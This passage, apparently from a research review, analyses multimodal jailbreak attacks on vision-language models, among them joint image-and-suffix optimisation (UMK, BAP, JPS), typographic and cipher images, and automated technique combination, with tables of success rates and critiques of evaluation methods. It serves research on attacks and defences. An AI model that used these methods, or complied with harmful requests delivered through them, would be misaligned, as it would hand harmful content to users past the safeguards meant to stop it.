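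| Circuit breakers, Mistral 7B | ASR | 15.7% | 100% |
| FARE encoder, 8/255 | Caption score | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| Encoder pretrained on attacks, 8/255 | Caption score | 64.1 | 41.6 |

The rows aren't comparable, because a budget limited the attacks on the encoders but not those on the circuit breakers. Still, under the stronger attack, the encoder pretrained on attacks kept about two thirds of its measured protection, while the circuit breakers kept none.

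Sometimes a defence appears to work only because the attack wasn't made for it. Malik and colleagues perturbed pictures while LLaVA was answering a standard request for a caption, then changed the wording of the request. Warning one of their robust models that the picture might be adversarial raised its caption score at 8/255 from 44.1 to 52.5. Opening the request with an irrelevant sentence about clouds over a forgotten city raised it to 59.2. The scores rose because the perturbation was fitted to the original wording, and almost any change to that wording made it less effective. An attacker who knew the new wording could perturb the picture using that wording instead.

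Secrecy therefore helps protect a hosted product. Noise, cleaning and filters are easy to add, and an outsider who doesn't know the details will often fail against them. But as Qi and colleagues noted, they don't protect a model that people run on their own computers, because the user can leave them out. A hardened encoder or a circuit breaker is built into the published weights, though a user may still be able to remove it. FARE, for example, works in existing models because its vectors resemble those of the original CLIP, so anyone who has the weights can put the original back.

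## 2024 to 2026: perturbing both inputs, and attacks that need no noise

Researchers built the first joint attacks, which perturb both the image and the text, in 2024 because they thought attacks on a single input were reaching their limits. Joint attacks might also get past most defences, which protect only one input, but that was not the researchers' motive.

Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt*, argued that a multimodal model combines image and text before it answers, so perturbing only the image can't fully exploit the model. This argument isn't strong, because perturbing one input may be enough, and perturbed images alone had already succeeded for more than 90% of requests on some models.

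Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) reported in *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models* that Qi and colleagues' adversarial image made MiniGPT-4 abusive but stopped it from following instructions. When asked for a computer virus, it wrote a rant about humans carrying one. With an image optimised to make the model begin its replies affirmatively, it sometimes agreed to a harmful request but then wrote something harmless.

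### One loss, two searches

The joint attack of Wang, Ji and colleagues, called UMK, looks for an image x and a suffix s that together make the model agree:

(x*, s*) = argmin over x, s of Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | x, [qᵢ; s])

As before, qᵢ is a harmful request and aᵢ is the affirmative opening of a reply to it. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for both the image and the text. Projected gradient descent then adjusts the pixels, and GCG swaps the tokens.

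A joint search over the image and the suffix can always leave either one unchanged, so its lowest possible loss is never higher than that of a search over one input. Experiments are needed to measure how much the second input helps and how much computation it adds.

UMK begins with 5,000 steps on the image alone, using the 66 insulting sentences of Qi and colleagues as the target. It then spends 2,000 steps on the image and a 20-token suffix together, using affirmative openings. Wang and colleagues tested it on MiniGPT-4 with 100 new requests and judged the answers by hand:

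| Perturbed input | Target | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 37% |
| Text (GCG) | Affirmative openings | 50% |
| Image | Insults | 64% |
| Image | Affirmative openings | 83% |
| Image | Insults, then affirmative openings | 89% |
| Image and text | Affirmative openings | 92% |
| Image and text (UMK) | Insults, then affirmative openings | 96% |

UMK outperformed Qi and colleagues' adversarial image by 32 points, but 25 of those points came from the second target and the additional steps. The fairest comparison is with the image attack that used both targets, which failed on 11 of the 100 requests, while UMK failed on 4. This 7-point gain is modest, and some of it could be luck with so few requests.

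The researchers also tested whether UMK did better only because it had more to adjust. They replaced the suffix with a second perturbed image, which takes up 32 token positions instead of 20. On the 40 instructions of Qi and colleagues, the two images succeeded 73.5% of the time and UMK 90.5%, if the categories have the sizes inferred earlier. So having more to adjust doesn't guarantee more success. But this is a poor control, because the two images did worse than even the single image of Qi and colleagues, which succeeded 81.5% of the time. MiniGPT-4 was trained on single images, and when given two, it often produced a response that repeated its agreement to help or ended right after it.

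### Rewriting the request

BAP, an attack by Ying and colleagues, first uses gradients to optimise an image for 3,000 steps, within a budget of 32/255, so that the model responds positively to any prompt. ChatGPT then reads the model's refusal and rewrites the request, up to five times.

They reported averages over 13 topics. In five of these, including legal and financial advice, the models complied with 80% to 92% of requests without any attack. Leaving out those five gives a clearer comparison:

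| Model | No attack | Qi and colleagues' image | Topical picture with keywords | BAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 5.3% | 15.6% | 20.4% | 53.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 15.2% | 44.2% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 6.3% | 30.4% | 45.6% | 53.0% |

BAP did best on all three models, although on InstructBLIP it was only 7 points ahead of a picture with no optimised noise. It was the only attack that could try again after a refusal. If the image of Qi and colleagues had an independent 15.6% chance of success on each of five attempts against MiniGPT-4, it would succeed at least once 57% of the time, which is more often than BAP did. Some requests are harder than others, so retrying would actually raise the success rate by less than this.

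The wording probably matters too, since the first rewrite brought the largest gain. Ying and colleagues found that success fell by up to 49.5 points without any rewriting. Their experiment shows that persuasive text makes a perturbed image much more effective, but it doesn't separate the effect of better wording from that of additional attempts.

### Does a second input help with transfer?

In *Align is not Enough*, a different team, Wang and colleagues, used joint perturbations to attack models other than the surrogate. They made one set of attacks on LLaVA 7B and another on MiniGPT-v2 7B, using 25 requests, and tested them on 100 others. GPT-4 judged whether each answer did what the request asked. The rows for other models are averages over ten targets with between 6 and 17 billion parameters:

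| Surrogate | Target | GCG suffix | Qi and colleagues' image | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | Itself | 75.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| LLaVA 7B | Ten other models | 44.0% | 42.7% | 53.0% |
| MiniGPT-v2 7B | Itself | 77.0% | 66.0% | 85.0% |
| MiniGPT-v2 7B | Ten other models | 37.4% | 37.2% | 58.8% |

The joint attack led in every row, with a suffix half as long as GCG's. It alternates between the inputs for 50 rounds, each with 50 steps on the image and 20 on the suffix, for a total of 2,500 image steps and 1,000 suffix steps. The image-only attack took 5,000 steps, and GCG took 500. But the joint attack also computes gradients at five nearby points at every step to avoid overfitting, so it used about 15,000 image gradients, three times as many as the image-only attack.

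This additional sampling explains little of the lead, because removing it from either input lowered the success rate by at most 6 points on the three models tested. The choice of target matters more. An image made with the team's own method and no suffix succeeded 70% of the time on LLaVA 7B, so adding the suffix raised the success rate there by 10 points, rather than the 34 a reader would infer from the table.

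In the same test, the joint attack from LLaVA scored 55% on MiniGPT-v2 and 64% on MiniGPT-4, only 5 points more on each than the best ordinary attack, a GCG suffix (50% and 59%). The joint attack's scores fell to 15% and 27% without its suffix, and to 25% and 32% without its image. These drops don't establish that transfer needs both inputs, because the reduced versions scored well below the ordinary GCG suffix and so were weak attacks to begin with.

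The transfer tables also lack a no-attack baseline. On mPLUG-Owl2, all three attacks transferred from LLaVA scored between 64% and 73%, but the model might often comply even without an attack. On GPT-4o, when the prompt included one worked example, the joint attack succeeded on 2% of requests and GCG on 3%. UMK transferred even worse when Cui and colleagues tested it later, and its makers had already listed poor transfer as a limitation.

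Perturbing both inputs therefore looks worthwhile for an attacker who can do it, but the gain over comparable attacks is usually 5 to 10 points. That gain doesn't support the claim that single-input attacks had stopped working.

### More successes, or better answers?

Most of these comparisons depend on automatic judges. Chen, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *JPS*, tested two widely used judges by pairing harmful requests with answers that didn't match them. Llama Guard 3 still counted 98% of the pairs as successful jailbreaks, and the HarmBench classifier counted 62%. Both judges detect harmful text but often don't detect when it fails to answer the request.

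The researchers therefore added a second measure, the malicious intent fulfilment rate (MIFR). A reasoning model infers what the person wanted and judges whether the answer provides it. The paper defines MIFR in one place as a share of all answers and in another as a share of successful ones. The published numbers fit the first definition, because some are higher than the corresponding ASR.

Their attack, JPS, gives each input its own job. The perturbed image, within a budget of 32/255, is meant to weaken refusal. The "steering" text is meant to make the answer relevant and specific, and a group of language-model agents rewrites it after scoring the model's previous answers. The attack alternates between the two for five rounds. Each cell below gives the ASR and then the MIFR on 200 HarmBench requests:

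| Attack | InternVL2 8B | Qwen2-VL 7B | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAP | 55.5% / 38.5% | 59.0% / 37.0% | 61.0% / 39.0% |
| UMK | 44.5% / 37.5% | 48.5% / 40.0% | 85.0% / 74.0% |
| JPS | 93.5% / 86.5% | 89.5% / 76.5% | 98.0% / 83.0% |
| JPS without the perturbed image | 18.5% / 14.5% | 42.5% / 36.5% | 96.5% / 83.5% |
| JPS without the steering text | 80.5% / 74.0% | 81.0% / 74.5% | 84.0% / 75.5% |

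ASR clearly overstates what an attacker gets. On Qwen2-VL, BAP's rate falls from 59% to 37% when only useful answers count.

The evidence for the division of labour is weaker. Removing the image made the attack much less successful on InternVL2, but on MiniGPT-4 the text alone worked as well as both inputs together. If the steering text mainly improved the answers, adding it should raise MIFR relative to ASR. That ratio stayed at about 92% on InternVL2, and fell from 92% to 85% on Qwen2-VL and from 90% to 85% on MiniGPT-4. Adding the text produced more successful jailbreaks but did not make them more likely to be useful.

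The choice of measure can also change which attack looks strongest. On InternVL2, with requests from MM-SafetyBench, UMK had an ASR of 79.4%, compared with 68.0% for a topical picture with keywords written on it. But the picture, which contained no optimised noise, had a higher MIFR, at 64.2% compared with 38.6% for UMK.

### Pictures that carry the request

FigStep, from November 2023, draws the harmful instruction as text on a plain background and pairs it with an innocuous typed prompt. MM-SafetyBench adds a generated scene on the same topic. HADES also hides the harmful content in a generated picture. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* that HADES refines its inputs over several rounds using feedback.

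None of these needs gradients from the attacked model to convey its message. Gradients help an attacker find a pattern that no person could guess, because its effect depends on a particular model's weights. The meaning of a written word or a recognisable object doesn't depend on those weights, and developers have already trained their models to understand it. The attacker can therefore make the picture with ordinary software and send it to any model that reads well enough. Removing noise is a poor defence against such pictures because their exact pixel values hardly matter.

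In May 2026, Azulay and colleagues compared pictures of this kind with equivalent text on six recent models. Their visual cipher replaces the words of a request with symbols and supplies a key in a second picture. The text version uses invented words and a typed key. Three language models judged the answers, and a request counted as a success if at least one of five attempts produced a clear and usable answer:

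| Model | Text cipher | Visual cipher | FigStep | HADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% | 40.9% | 45.9% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 97.5% | 10.1% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% | 14.5% | 10.1% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 84.9% | 87.4% | 11.3% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 86.8% | 86.2% | 49.1% | 11.0% |

With a single attempt on Claude Haiku 4.5, the visual cipher succeeded 15.1% of the time and the text cipher 4.4%. Such a large difference was unusual. On the other five models, the two ciphers were within about 8 points of each other, so the cipher itself mattered more than whether it used an image or text. FigStep, an older and simpler attack, did slightly better than the visual cipher on Claude Haiku 4.5 but much worse on most of the other models.

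Azulay and colleagues tried three more visual attacks, each with a text counterpart. The first replaces a harmful object in a scene with a harmless one, the second replaces a harmful word shown in a picture, and the third hides a concept in a visual riddle. Across these attacks and the ciphers, the visual version worked better than the text version in 11 of 23 comparisons. The riddles worked better as text on all five models with results for both versions.

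The researchers concluded that safety training on text doesn't automatically carry over to pictures. Their results support this for particular models and attacks, but don't show that pictures are the weaker input in general. Some visual attacks failed because the model misunderstood the picture, not because it refused, so these attacks could become more effective as models get better at interpreting pictures. However, a small filter on the output caught most of the successful visual-cipher answers.

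### Programs that choose the combination

Newer attacks choose their techniques automatically. Zhao and colleagues listed 30 techniques, half for text and half for images, ranging from role-play to rearranged picture panels. A language model picks six that fit together, three for each input, and other models write the text and draw the picture. The attack averaged a 95.5% success rate on five models, but it keeps querying the target until it succeeds or reaches a limit.

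*PolyJailbreak*, by Wang and colleagues, similarly uses reinforcement learning to combine techniques from a library, and succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini. Neither rate is comparable to the success rate of one fixed image used for every request. Both attacks show that an attacker without the model's weights can search over meaningful changes to a prompt, much as an attacker with the weights searches over pixels.

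### Sorting the attacks

Surveys disagree about how to classify these attacks. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) divides attacks and defences into unimodal and multimodal. *Defense-to-Attack* (2025) separates unimodal from bimodal attacks, and counts the image attacks of Carlini and colleagues and of Niu and colleagues as unimodal. Jiang and colleagues classify the same two papers under cross-modal attacks, and describe Niu and colleagues' attack as exploiting contradictions between image and text, but that attack doesn't require the two to contradict each other.

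This question does not arise in other classifications. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts image attacks by whether the attacker has white-box or black-box access. Jain and colleagues sort by the attacker's goal and record access separately. Of the 65 studies they cover, 36 assume black-box access and 16 assume white-box access, in which the attacker needs the target's weights.

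Luo and colleagues distinguish optimised perturbations from harmful content inserted into pictures, and Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction. This is probably the most useful distinction for a defender, because a hardened encoder is made to resist noise, while a filter that scans pictures can catch written words.

Unimodal and multimodal attacks developed largely in parallel. The first image jailbreaks appeared in June 2023 and GCG's suffixes in July. That same July, Shayegani and colleagues combined an encoder-matched image with a handwritten question, and FigStep followed in November. Only the joint optimisation of both inputs came clearly later, with UMK in May 2024 and BAP in June. By then, researchers had been studying image-only, text-only and combined attacks for most of a year, and they kept improving image-only attacks afterwards.
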